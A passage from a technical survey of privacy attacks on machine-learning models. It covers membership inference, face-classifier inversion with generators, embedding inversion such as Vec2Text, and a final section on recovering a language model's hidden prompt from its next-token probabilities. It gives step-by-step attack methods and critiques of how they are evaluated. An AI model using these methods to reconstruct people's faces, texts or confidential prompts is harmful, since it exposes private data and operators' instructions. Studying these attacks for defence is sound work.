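| Test set | Best reported attack | Classifier without the model |
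|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| VL-MIA, 32-token texts | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| VL-MIA, 64-token texts | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| VL-MIA, Flickr photographs | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA, larger Flickr set | 0.740 | 0.986 |
| VL-MIA, DALL-E images | 0.840 | 0.999 |

The classifiers beat the attacks on all three image sets but on only one of the four text sets, and only narrowly there. The best attack on Flickr photographs scored 0.942 and the best on WikiMIA-hard scored 0.640, but this doesn't show that images leak more than text, because the difference could come entirely from how researchers collected the non-members. One image set, LAION-MI, largely passed the check. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier identified 1.1% of its members and the best attack identified 2.4%.

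In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a vision-language model using only public training data, so they knew which images were members. They chose non-members from similar sources for each of three training stages. Ten attacks had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527, and none identified more than 7.8% of members at a false positive rate of 5%.

Miyamoto and colleagues call these results indistinguishable from guessing, which is too strong for the lowest scores. With 1,000 images in each group, chance would seldom move an AUC more than about 0.03 from 0.5. The score of 0.407 came from the stage where members and non-members still differed most. A classifier using only the images reached 0.583 at that stage. In the best-matched stage, the same classifier scored 0.515 and the attacks scored between 0.484 and 0.527.

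Emelyanov and colleagues also ran the same attack of their own on models for images, video and audio. It alters the text of a question 24 times, leaves the image or recording unchanged, and trains a detector on how the model's loss changes. Average AUCs were 0.887 for images, 0.884 for video and 0.813 for audio. These averages cover different models and include detectors trained on one model and tested on another. When the detector was trained and tested on the same model, the AUCs for the two audio models were 0.877 and 1.000, so the lower audio average comes largely from poor transfer between them. All the target models were fine-tuned, and the results may partly reflect that they had learned the format of the questions.

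### Attacks on the match between image and text

Some attacks have no counterpart for a model that handles only images or only text. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that asks a model to describe an image, then uses a separate model to measure how well the description matches the image. They expect better descriptions of images from the training set. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack reached an AUC of 0.821 and identified 33.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%.

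However, this result was on the VL-MIA Flickr photographs, where a classifier that ignores the model does better. On 200 of the photographs, the attack also scored 0.736 against GPT-4 and 0.738 against Claude 3. Two unrelated commercial models would be expected to give such similar results if the older photographs were simply easier to describe. Repeating the test with descriptions from a model known not to have trained on any of the images would be a useful control.

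Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, have better evidence. Their targets are contrastive models, which learn to give an image or recording an embedding close to that of its caption. The attacker has the model's parameters and a person's name, but no photograph:

1. Starting from random noise, the attacker adjusts an image until its embedding is as close as possible to the name's embedding.
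2. The attacker repeats this from many random starts and records how close the embeddings get and how much they vary.
3. The attacker does the same for made-up strings and calls the name a member if its results look unusual by comparison.

If the model was trained on the name paired with a face, the searches should end closer to the name and agree more with one another. Cheng and colleagues trained their own models on photographs of 100 celebrities and held out another 100, so they knew who was a member. With one photograph per person, the attack was right 91.7% of the time on a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. In a test where 10% of the candidates were members, it identified 90% of the members at a false positive rate of 3.2%, so about a quarter of the candidates it flagged would be non-members.

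On the same photographs, accuracy fell to 68.4% when the image encoder was a transformer, ViT-B/32. Changing the network can therefore change the result a great deal even when the data stay the same, which is another reason for caution about the molecule study. Oddly, accuracy on the ResNet-50 model was no better with 75 photographs per person (90.3%) than with one, although repetition usually makes membership easier to detect.

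### An experiment that would isolate the form

Molecules are a good starting point because software can turn the same molecule into a SMILES string, a graph and a drawing. A researcher could train transformers on all three, using the tokens of the string, the atoms of the graph and the patches of the drawing as inputs. The models would have similar numbers of parameters, start from random values and train on the same molecules and labels. For each form, the researcher would train 256 shadow models, one on each of the same 256 random halves of the data. The researcher could then use LiRA to compare how exposed each molecule is in each form.

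Some forms will be easier to learn than others, so the researcher would run the experiment twice, once training every model for the same number of passes over the data and once stopping every model at the same test loss. If graphs leaked less only when the number of passes was equal, the likely reason would be differences in how closely the models had fitted the data when training stopped.

Another group of models would keep the graphs but replace the transformer with a message-passing network. If only this group leaked less, the protection would come from the message-passing network. If the graph transformers also leaked less, the form of the data would be the better explanation.

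SMILES strings have few of the paraphrases and quotations found in ordinary language, and drawings of molecules vary much less than photographs. A collection of letters, stored both as text and as scanned pages, would allow a similar comparison on more natural data. The experiment could not include single nodes of a larger graph, because turning a node into a string or a picture either removes its links to other records or copies those records into the node's own record.

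## Model inversion on images and the role of prior knowledge

An attacker who inverts a model looks for the input $\hat{x}$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(\hat{x})$, the sum of a term for matching the target $y$, such as a person's name, and a weighted term for plausibility. Zhou and colleagues describe inversion as approximating $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of each image given the output. By Bayes' rule,

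$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) + \text{constant},$$

so if $\mathcal{L} = -\log f_\theta(\hat{x})_y$, $\mathcal{R} = -\log p(\hat{x})$ and $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is the most probable image. Without the second term, all images that give the model the same confidence are equally good answers, including those that look like static.

For an image, $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the loss on the target name or, if the attacker has a full list of confidence scores, the squared distance from that list. The oldest choices for $\mathcal{R}$ are simple rules about pixels. One of them, total variation, sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Minimising it removes static, but a blank grey square scores zero, the best possible value.

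### Searching for each image or training a decoder

An attacker can run a new search for every target, or train a decoder once and reuse it. To train a decoder $g_\phi$, the attacker collects public images $x_i$, queries the target model for its outputs, and minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert g_\phi(f_\theta(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2.$$

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, used this method against face classifiers with only query access, training on generic faces. They cite a time of about 6 seconds per image for a search and 5 milliseconds for a trained decoder. To produce a face for a name, they trained the decoder on classifier outputs reduced to a 1 for the predicted person and 0 for everyone else.

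When a decoder is trained to minimise squared error, its best strategy is to return the average of all the images that fit an output. Detailed confidence scores may fit only a few images, but a label alone fits every image in the class. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) attacked the messages that an audit of wrong labels had produced about individual images. The decoder's images were typical of their classes and slightly further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the class average was.

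### Pixel search and its failure on deep networks

The warfarin attack could check every possible genotype, but there are too many possible images to check them all. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used gradients instead. Their attack starts from an image of zeros, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence that the image shows a chosen person, adjusts all the pixels to raise that confidence, and repeats this up to 5,000 times.

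Three classifiers were trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people. Online workers then tried to match each face reconstructed from a classifier to one of five photographs, or to say that the person was not there. For softmax regression, the simplest model, the workers were right 75% of the time and identified the person in up to 87% of the sets that included them. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The two neural networks with hidden layers classified faces more accurately, but their reconstructions were faint or blurred.

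Softmax regression is easy to invert because it stores one weight per pixel for each person. If $w_k$ is the set of weights for person $k$, then

$$\nabla_x \log f(x)_y = w_y - \sum_k f(x)_k\, w_k.$$

In softmax regression, the gradient is the target's weights minus a weighted average of everyone's weights. The result is a rough picture of how the target's face differs from the others, a template that a deep network doesn't have.

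*The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) ran the pixel search against three deep classifiers trained on 30,000 CelebA photographs of 1,000 celebrities. The target networks assigned the resulting images to the right people, but the images were meaningless patterns, and a second classifier recognised almost none of them. Training had shaped each network's outputs on photographs of faces, a tiny share of all possible images. Many patterns that aren't faces also happen to get high confidence, and the search finds one of them long before it finds a face.

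### Searching a generator's latent space

*The Secret Revealer* also introduced GMI, which restricts the search to realistic faces. The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network on public photographs of other people. Its generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into an image, while its discriminator $D$ learns to tell generated images from real ones. The attacker then looks for

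$$z^* = \arg\min_z\ -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log f_\theta(G(z))_y,$$

and outputs $G(z^*)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $J_G(z)^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, where $J_G(z)$ records how each pixel responds to a small change in each component of $z$. Any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot follow drops out, including most of the static that ruined the pixel search.

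When GMI attacked a ResNet-152 classifier, the second classifier identified 44% of the reconstructions as the right person. It identified none of the images that the generator produced without using the target model.

Several attacks improved on GMI. KEDMI, introduced in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues), trains the generator using the target model's predictions on public images. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can skip this training and use a publicly available generator, StyleGAN2, against many different face classifiers.

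Struppek and colleagues also found that the search tends to stall. The slope of the usual loss with respect to the model's raw score for the target is $f_\theta(x)_y - 1$, where $f_\theta(x)_y$ is the model's confidence in the target. At a confidence of 0.5 the slope is −0.5, but at 0.99 it is only −0.01, so the image almost stops changing even if the face is still wrong. Their attack, PPA, uses a loss whose slope shrinks more slowly. It also crops the candidate images at random during the search and keeps those that still score well after such changes.

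Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made PPA stronger by taking steps ten times as large and using a loss with a target confidence of about 1.05. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the loss still has a slope of about −0.05 when the model is certain. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) instead averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of each candidate, which reduces the part of the gradient that points toward changes the generator can't make.

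All the attacks in the table use the target model's parameters.

| Attack | Target model and private data | Who judged the result | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | Softmax regression, 40 people | Online workers, person in line-up | Up to 87% |
| Pixel search | ResNet-152, 1,000 people from CelebA | Second classifier | 0% |
| GMI | ResNet-152, 1,000 people from CelebA | Second classifier | 44% |
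| PPA | ResNet-152, celebrities from FaceScrub | Second classifier | 82% |
| PPA as adapted by Smith and colleagues | ResNet-152, celebrities from FaceScrub | Second classifier | 97% |

Other recent attacks replace the adversarial network with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise in many small steps. *DiffMI* (2025) searches the latent space of a fixed, pretrained diffusion model for a face whose embedding matches one from a face-recognition system, so the attacker doesn't have to train a generator for each target. Better generators produce more convincing faces, but the missing details they fill in can look convincing even when they are wrong.

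### When the model returns only a label

An attacker without the model's parameters can estimate gradients from confidence scores by changing one pixel at a time. Fredrikson and colleagues calculated that this would take 50 to 80 days per face on their two larger models, because each step needed about 20,000 queries. Searching a latent space takes fewer queries because it has far fewer dimensions. Later attacks use methods that need no gradient, such as genetic algorithms.

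If the model returns only a name, the attacker cannot rank two candidate faces that both get the label "Ana", and a small change to either usually leaves the output the same. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) addresses this by testing points on a sphere around the current latent vector. If they all produce faces with the right label, the attack enlarges the sphere. If some do not, it moves away from those points, towards the middle of the region that the model labels "Ana", where its hidden confidence is probably higher.

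Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, instead get the missing gradients from a surrogate classifier. They generate many faces, label them with the target model, train the surrogate on those labels, and run a white-box attack on it. This works because networks tend to learn typical examples first, so the target is usually also confident about the faces that the surrogate is most confident about. Their attack beat the sphere search by more than 15 percentage points on every benchmark they tested. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) uses labels more directly, as conditions for training a diffusion model.

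The sphere search came close to the best white-box results in several experiments and far outperformed an attack that used confidence scores. Labels can't contain more information than the scores that determine them, so the score-based attack must have been poor. An attacker with label-only access mainly loses efficiency, because the sphere search needs many queries for each face, and the surrogate has to be trained and adds errors of its own.

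Access to a model's parameters doesn't guarantee a usable gradient. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that storing a classifier's parameters as 8-bit integers blocked the gradients that one white-box attack needed.

### Does the reconstruction look like the person?

A reconstructed face reveals training data only if it resembles the person and the resemblance comes from the attacked model rather than from the generator. If "training data" means the photographs themselves, the reconstruction must also reproduce something specific to those photographs.

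*Deep Models Under the GAN* warned as early as 2017 that an attacker might mistake a meaningless image for recovered sensitive information. Researchers therefore score reconstructions with a second classifier. But they normally train it on the same private photographs and for the same task as the target model, and images that fool one network often fool another.

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) re-scored 27 attack set-ups by asking Gemini 2.0, which accepts both images and text, whether each reconstruction showed the same person (or, in one set-up, the same dog breed) as four real photographs. No attack reached 80% by this measure, although several had scored above 90% with a second classifier. The table gives some of the results, including those for two attacks not yet described. PLG-MI trains its generator on labels from the target model, and IF-GMI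 also searches the generator's internal features.

| Attack and target model | Private photographs | Generator's training images | Second classifier | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet-152 | FaceScrub | FFHQ (Flickr portraits) | 86.8% | 30.3% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | MetFaces (faces in works of art) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
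| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| KEDMI, IR152 | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 79.3% | 66.7% |
| KEDMI, IR152 | CelebA | FFHQ | 52.2% | 37.7% |

Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial features, patterns that influence a classifier's decision without making the face look more like the target. The second classifier accepted 89% of the PPA reconstructions that did not resemble the target, but only 0.9% of ordinary photographs of strangers paired with random names. This control is too easy, because a failed reconstruction may still have the target's hair or face shape, while a random stranger usually won't. A fairer control would use photographs of strangers whom the target model already mistakes for the target.

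Gemini makes mistakes too. Ho and colleagues showed 300 reconstructions to four people each and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of those that people considered a match, but also 23% of those they did not. In another comparison with human judgement, the second classifier had a false positive rate of 44% and Gemini 15%. When the second classifier is compared with Gemini instead, its false positive rate for PPA on ResNet-18 is 90%. The standard measure is therefore inflated, but probably by less than the comparison with Gemini suggests.

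*DiffMI* addresses this kind of objection by testing its faces on several recognition models not used in the attack. A match on all of them is better evidence than a match on one, if the models don't share the same weaknesses. It also shows that the image could impersonate the person on other systems, which is a security problem even if no human would see the likeness.

Smith and colleagues found that the choice of classifier can raise or lower the score. They scored the same PPA reconstructions from FaceScrub models with an ordinary classifier and with one trained on deliberately perturbed images, which makes a model rely more on visible facial structure. Switching from the ordinary classifier to the other lowered measured success from 82% to 46% for an undefended target, but raised it from 43% to 90% for a target that had itself been trained on perturbed images. The fall supports Ho and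 colleagues. The rise may mean that the ordinary classifier had failed to identify recognisable faces, as Smith and colleagues suggest, but it could also reflect similarities between two models trained in the same way. Human judgements of the same images would help distinguish between these explanations.

A low attack success rate may also mean only that the search failed. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) multiplied an ordinary face classifier's raw scores by a constant, which makes the classifier more confident without changing any predicted label. PPA's success rate fell from 90% to 56% because faces far from the target now received nearly full confidence, so the search stopped too early. The model still contained everything it had learned, and an attacker with the parameters could undo the multiplication.

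### How much the public photographs supplied

The resemblance depends on the target model as well as the generator. In the GMI experiments, the generator without the target model never produced a face that the second classifier recognised. It matched the person's sex 51% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 74% for the full attack. When the attacker also had a photograph with the centre of the face blocked out, filling the gap from public data alone succeeded in 34% of cases. Adding the strongest of the three target models raised this to 82%.

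Most of what makes the picture look like a photograph comes from the public data used to train the generator, which supplies the skin, the lighting and the general arrangement of a face. Struppek and colleagues point out that their generator even adds backgrounds, although the private photographs had none. The classifier only has to learn what distinguishes each person from the others in the training set. If one man is the only person with a red beard, the classifier may learn little about his nose, and the generator will give him a plausible one. Someone looking at the finished portrait can't tell that the beard came from the classifier and the nose from the generator.

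An attacker could get some idea of which features come from the model by repeating the search from many random starting points. Features that vary between runs probably come from the generator. Those that stay the same may come from the model, but they could also be common among the public photographs, so the attacker would have to compare them with faces generated for other names.

The generator also limits what an attack can find. When the generators were trained on Flickr portraits instead of other CelebA photographs, success rates as judged by Gemini fell from 74% to 48% for PLG-MI and from 67% to 38% for KEDMI. When the generator was trained on works of art, IF-GMI hardly ever produced a likeness, although the second classifier still accepted 72.5% of its images.

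How closely the public images resemble the private ones seems to matter more than how many there are. In the GMI experiments, reducing the public data from 1,000 people to 100 lowered the attack's success rate by at most 7 percentage points, while switching to a collection with more sunglasses and different framing lowered it by more than 20 points. Cropping and aligning the faces recovered about half or more of that loss.

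### A likeness or a particular photograph

Fang and colleagues define a successful inversion as one whose results closely resemble the training dataset. Most attacks on face classifiers have a more modest goal. Struppek and colleagues say they aim only to show the person's characteristics, not to recreate the training photographs, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the field's goal similarly. *SecretGen* (2022) treats recovering individual training examples as a separate goal, which it calls instance-level inversion.

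The usual tests can't distinguish recovering specific training photographs from capturing a person's general appearance. The model had never trained on the photographs of the target that Fredrikson and colleagues showed to workers. A correct match therefore shows that the attack captured the person's general appearance, but not which photographs were in the training set. Testing with a second classifier has the same limitation, because the classifier accepts any good likeness.

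A researcher could test whether an attack recovers a particular photograph by training pairs of models with and without it, keeping the person's other photographs in both. If reconstructions from the models trained with the photograph were consistently closer to it, for instance by including an unusual hat, the attack would have recovered something from it. The distinction between recovering a person's likeness and recovering a particular photograph matters less when the training set contains fewer photographs of each person, and nearly disappears when it contains only one.

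Recovering a likeness can still be a serious breach of privacy if the attacker knew only a name, because each class in a face classifier is one person. GMI also attacked a model that identifies diseases from chest X-rays, and a second classifier assigned 71% of the reconstructed images to the intended disease. Those images show what a disease looks like in general, and there is no reason to think that they show any patient's chest. The same success rate would therefore indicate a privacy risk for a face classifier but possibly none for the X-ray model.

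The distinction also affects which models are most at risk. *The Secret Revealer* proves that the more a model's predictions depend on the sensitive features, the closer an ideal attacker can get to the true distribution of those features for a given label. The proof assumes that the attacker has a good estimate of how common the features are overall. A model that depends heavily on these features can be highly exposed without being overconfident on its training records, because it leaks the connection between a name and a face, which also holds for new photographs. Regularisation that makes membership inference harder does not necessarily make this kind of inversion harder. In the GMI experiments, attacks were generally more successful on models trained with dropout, a common form of regularisation, because dropout improved the models' predictions.

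### Which steps need continuous inputs

Searching over pixels, applying the smoothness rule and averaging gradients over altered copies all require inputs that can change by small amounts. Searching over latent vectors also runs into difficulty with text and graphs. The latent vector $z$ is continuous whatever kind of data the generator produces, but the gradient has to pass through the generated record. If the generator outputs a definite word or link, a small change to $z$ usually changes nothing and occasionally swaps one word for another, so the search gets no useful gradient. Attacks on text and graphs often avoid this by letting tokens or links take intermediate values during the search.

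Methods that only compare candidates don't need a gradient, so a genetic algorithm or the sphere search could in principle work with a generator of sentences or molecules. The sphere search may work poorly, however, if neighbouring latent vectors produce unrelated records. Decoders are easier to adapt, since they can output a probability for each possible symbol instead of a pixel value. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) trains decoders to recover genetic sequences, which consist of discrete letters, from their embeddings.

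The model inversion objective requires only a way to compare outputs and some knowledge of which records are plausible. The warfarin attack met both requirements with a short list of genotypes and their frequencies. Partial success is harder to transfer from images to text, because a blurred average of several faces may still be recognisable, but averaging two surnames does not produce a name.

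## Recovering text: discrete tokens, embeddings and memorised passages

An attacker who uses gradients to search for text has to adjust the tokens' embeddings, because tokens can't change by small amounts. The search usually ends at a vector that doesn't match any token's embedding.

Suppose a classifier reads one-word messages and each word has an embedding of two numbers, $(v_1, v_2)$. Its confidence that a message is medical is

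$$\sigma\big(3 - 20(v_1 - 0.5)^2 - v_2^2\big).$$

The vocabulary contains "bank" at (0, 0), "train" at (1, 0) and "clinic" at (0.5, 1). A gradient search ends at (0.5, 0), where the model's confidence is 95%. This point is halfway between "bank" and "train", and rounding it to either word lowers the confidence to 12%. The correct word is "clinic", which gives 88%, but it is twice as far away, so rounding to the nearest word misses it.

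A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $10^{143}$ passages of 32 tokens, far fewer than the $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR images, so the number of possible texts isn't the main obstacle. The image search succeeds despite its larger space because following the slope of the objective leads to better candidates.

### Three ways around the rounding problem

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, let each position in the text hold a mixture of words during the search. Position $i$ has a list of adjustable scores $z_i$, one for every word $w$ in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average

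$$\hat{v}_i = \sum_w \mathrm{softmax}(z_i / T)_w\, v_w.$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and $v_w$ is the embedding of word $w$. The attacker uses gradients to adjust the scores, then picks the word with the largest weight at each position.

This continuous relaxation rules out vectors that no mixture of words could produce, but it still allows mixtures that aren't a single word, such as half "bank" and half "train". Lowering the temperature $T$ pushes the weights towards a single word but also shrinks the gradient. If two words' scores differ by 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.1$ they are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and a small change in the scores moves them over 400 times less. The search may then get stuck on whichever word scored highest early on.

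Song and Raghunathan used this and other methods on sentence embeddings and recovered 50% to 70% of the input words, without their order. Deep encoders were harder to invert because they can give sentences with similar meanings almost the same embedding, so the attack first estimated the output of a lower layer. When that output is just an average of word vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same result, so no search can recover the order.

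A second remedy is to use a language model as the prior, which restricts the search to fluent text, much as an image generator restricts it to realistic faces. The attacker can also avoid rounding by training a decoder on pairs of texts and model outputs, because the decoder gives a probability for each possible token.

### What text classifiers give away

*Text Revealer* (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, 2022) uses a language model to attack classifiers that label reviews or messages. The attacker has the classifier's parameters and a collection of public texts of the same kind.

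1. The attacker collects common phrases from the public texts as templates and fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on those texts.
2. GPT-2 continues a template.
3. The attacker adjusts GPT-2's internal activations, which are continuous, to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen label, such as a four-star rating.

In an attack on a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, the output contained 84.3% of the private reviews' tokens, excluding very common words. Output from GPT-2 without the classifier contained 73.2%, so most of the apparent success came from the public data. Counting tokens is also a weak test, because a plain search over embeddings scored 75.6% while producing nearly meaningless text. A second classifier assigned only 34% of the Yelp outputs to the intended rating, compared with 20% expected from random guessing among the five ratings.

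Even the published examples are inexact matches. One private review praised the atmosphere at The Parlor, a restaurant in Phoenix, and the matching output praised The Parlor's Mexican food. Zhang and colleagues chose the private sentence that best matched each output, which makes the attack look more successful. They had also split one collection of reviews at random into public and private parts, so the public part may have included other reviews of The Parlor. A useful control would compare the outputs with reviews that neither GPT-2 nor the classifier had trained on.

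Zhou and colleagues say the attack recovers templates representative of a label, rather than exact inputs. Unlike a name in a face classifier, a four-star rating applies to reviews by thousands of people, so a typical four-star review reveals little about any of them.

Classifiers can leak exact text under narrower conditions. In *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022) planted canaries, which are sentences containing secrets, in the training data. Their attacker knows the beginning of the sentence and its label, and uses the softmax relaxation to search for the rest. In the best configuration, the attack recovered a four-digit code with probability 0.5, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a single guess. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) reports similar success with canaries made of random tokens, but only for the last one to three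 tokens of a canary inserted 100 times.

### Vec2Text: guess, re-embed, correct

Many search services store an embedding of each passage and look for the stored embeddings closest to that of a query. A company might keep only the embeddings, believing that they hide the text. An attacker who steals them wants to recover the original passages. Those passages need not have been in the encoder's training data, so the attack does not rely on overconfidence on training records. Zhou and colleagues still count these attacks as model inversion because they reconstruct an input from what the model computed.

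Inverting embeddings or activations sometimes reveals training data as well. When several computers train a language model together, they may exchange activations computed on training texts, and inverting those activations recovers training data. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) also found that inverting an embedding could reveal sensitive information from the encoder's training set that was not in the input.

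Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, moved from recovering sets of words to whole sentences by training a decoder to write out the text behind an embedding. A single guess is seldom exact, however. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced Vec2Text, which improves the guess by checking it against the target embedding:

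1. The attacker embeds millions of public passages and trains a decoder to guess a text from its embedding.
2. The decoder guesses the text behind the stolen embedding $e$, and the attacker submits the guess $\hat{x}$ to the encoder $\phi$ to get $\phi(\hat{x})$.
3. A second network, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guessed text, and writes a revised text.
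4. The attacker embeds the revision and repeats the correction up to 50 times, looking for the text with the highest cosine similarity between $\phi(\hat{x})$ and $e$. The strongest version keeps several candidates in each round.

The attacker uses the corrector in place of the gradient. The corrector has learned which changes in wording tend to produce a given change in the embedding, so the attacker needs only the encoder's outputs. Discreteness even helps the attacker, because different texts rarely have identical embeddings. The attacker can therefore treat a cosine similarity of exactly 1 as confirmation that every word is right. An attacker reconstructing a face has no such confirmation that a plausible image is correct.

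The table shows the percentage of passages that the attack recovered exactly.

| Encoder | Average length in tokens | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Exact recovery falls steeply as passages get longer, although the reconstructions of the longer passages still shared most of their words with the originals. This is probably because the encoder preserves small differences in wording less well in longer texts, or because the search has more chances to go wrong. Storage capacity is unlikely to be the limit, since 81 tokens need only about 1,200 bits at roughly 15 bits per token, while an ada-002 embedding has 1,536 numbers and could hold nearly 25,000 bits at 16 bits each.

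An attacker may not need to recover every word of a text to learn private details. Morris and colleagues tested clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names in place of the patients' own. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names, compared with 11% of the full names from the first guess alone.

Elaasar and Lopes (*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, 2026) trained Vec2Text on newer commercial encoders. Among texts of 60 to 80 characters, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring differences in capitals and surrounding spaces. For Mistral's encoder, the figures were 18.5% and 31.6%. These are not upper limits, because the attack used at most five corrections and kept one candidate. With the same settings, it recovered only 11.1% of general instructions from GTR-base, from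 which Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages. The higher rate for health doesn't show that medical records are easier to recover, since the health texts were mostly short questions with stock phrasing.

### Attacks that need less access

Training Vec2Text for text-embedding-3-small took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, and the attacker has to repeat the training for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, an attack that avoids this repeated training. A general language model proposes likely next tokens, and the attacker embeds each partial text and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. The attacker then asks the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. A correction model, trained once on a single encoder, combines the attempts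 into a final text.

ZSinvert recovers the wording less accurately than Vec2Text. Its F1 score was between 50 and 60 out of 100 on four encoders. This score combines the share of the original's tokens that it recovered with the share of its own tokens that were right. Its saving in queries also shrinks as the number of targets grows. With 30 candidates and 30 possible next tokens for each, one pass over a 32-token passage takes about 28,000 queries. At nine passes each, 20 passages would take about 5 million queries, as many as Vec2Text needs to build its training set. ZSinvert therefore suits an attacker with a few valuable targets.

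Other attacks need fewer examples. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier decoders needed between 100,000 and 5 million pairs of texts and embeddings. It instead uses a few leaked pairs to fit a linear map from the victim's embeddings to those of the attacker's own encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a later attack, Zero2Text, that needs no leaked pairs and updates such a map as it queries the victim's encoder. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) avoids these queries by training a surrogate encoder on a small leaked set.

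*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that needs neither pairs nor access to the encoder that produced the stolen embeddings. It relies on different encoders arranging texts in similar patterns, so that two emails close together under one encoder tend to be close under another. Vec2vec learns to translate the stolen embeddings into those of a known encoder. Training rewards translations that resemble the known encoder's embeddings, preserve the similarities between texts, and yield the original embeddings when translated back. The attacker then runs ZSinvert on the translations.

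For some pairs of encoders, text reconstructed from vec2vec's translated embeddings revealed information about as many as 80% of 50 corporate emails. The test was lenient, because a reconstruction counted if a language model judged that it leaked any information about the original, and a correct topic could be enough. vec2vec also needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, it matched 81% of translations to the right text after training on 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, but only 1% after training on 10,000. It can also fail on unfamiliar data. For one pair of encoders, the match rate fell from 84% on text like the training data to 1% on medical records. Current attacks can therefore work without access to the encoder, but they mostly recover the subject and some details instead of the exact text.

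### Recovering a prompt from the next token's probabilities

*Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that an attacker can also recover much of a language model's input from its next-token probabilities. That input often includes hidden instructions that a company has placed before the user's message.

A model may list probabilities for 100,000 tokens, but it computes them from a much shorter vector. At each step, it summarises the text so far in a hidden state $h$ of $D$ numbers. Token $i$ has its own row of parameters $w_i$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{w_i \cdot h}$. Dividing by the probability of a reference token $r$ cancels the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

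$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_r} = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h.$$

Each log-ratio is therefore a linear function of the same $D$ numbers. Suppose $D = 2$, the reference token has parameters (0, 0), and three other tokens have parameters (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their log-ratios are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2$. The third is always the sum of the first two, so it adds no information. In general, $D$ suitably chosen log-ratios determine all the rest.

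*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compress the probabilities without losing information. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the paper estimates that an attacker needs about 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277. The attacker doesn't know the parameters $w_i$, so the compressed result is the hidden state multiplied by an unknown matrix. That matrix is the same for every prompt, and a decoder trained on examples can learn to work with it.

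The compression makes it practical to use many steps of the model's reply. With one step, the attack recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, about the same as the best earlier method. With 64 steps, it recovered 51%, because some words in the prompt only influence the reply later. The rate also depended on the kind of prompt, reaching 60% for requests to write code but only 13% for a set of conversations with an assistant.

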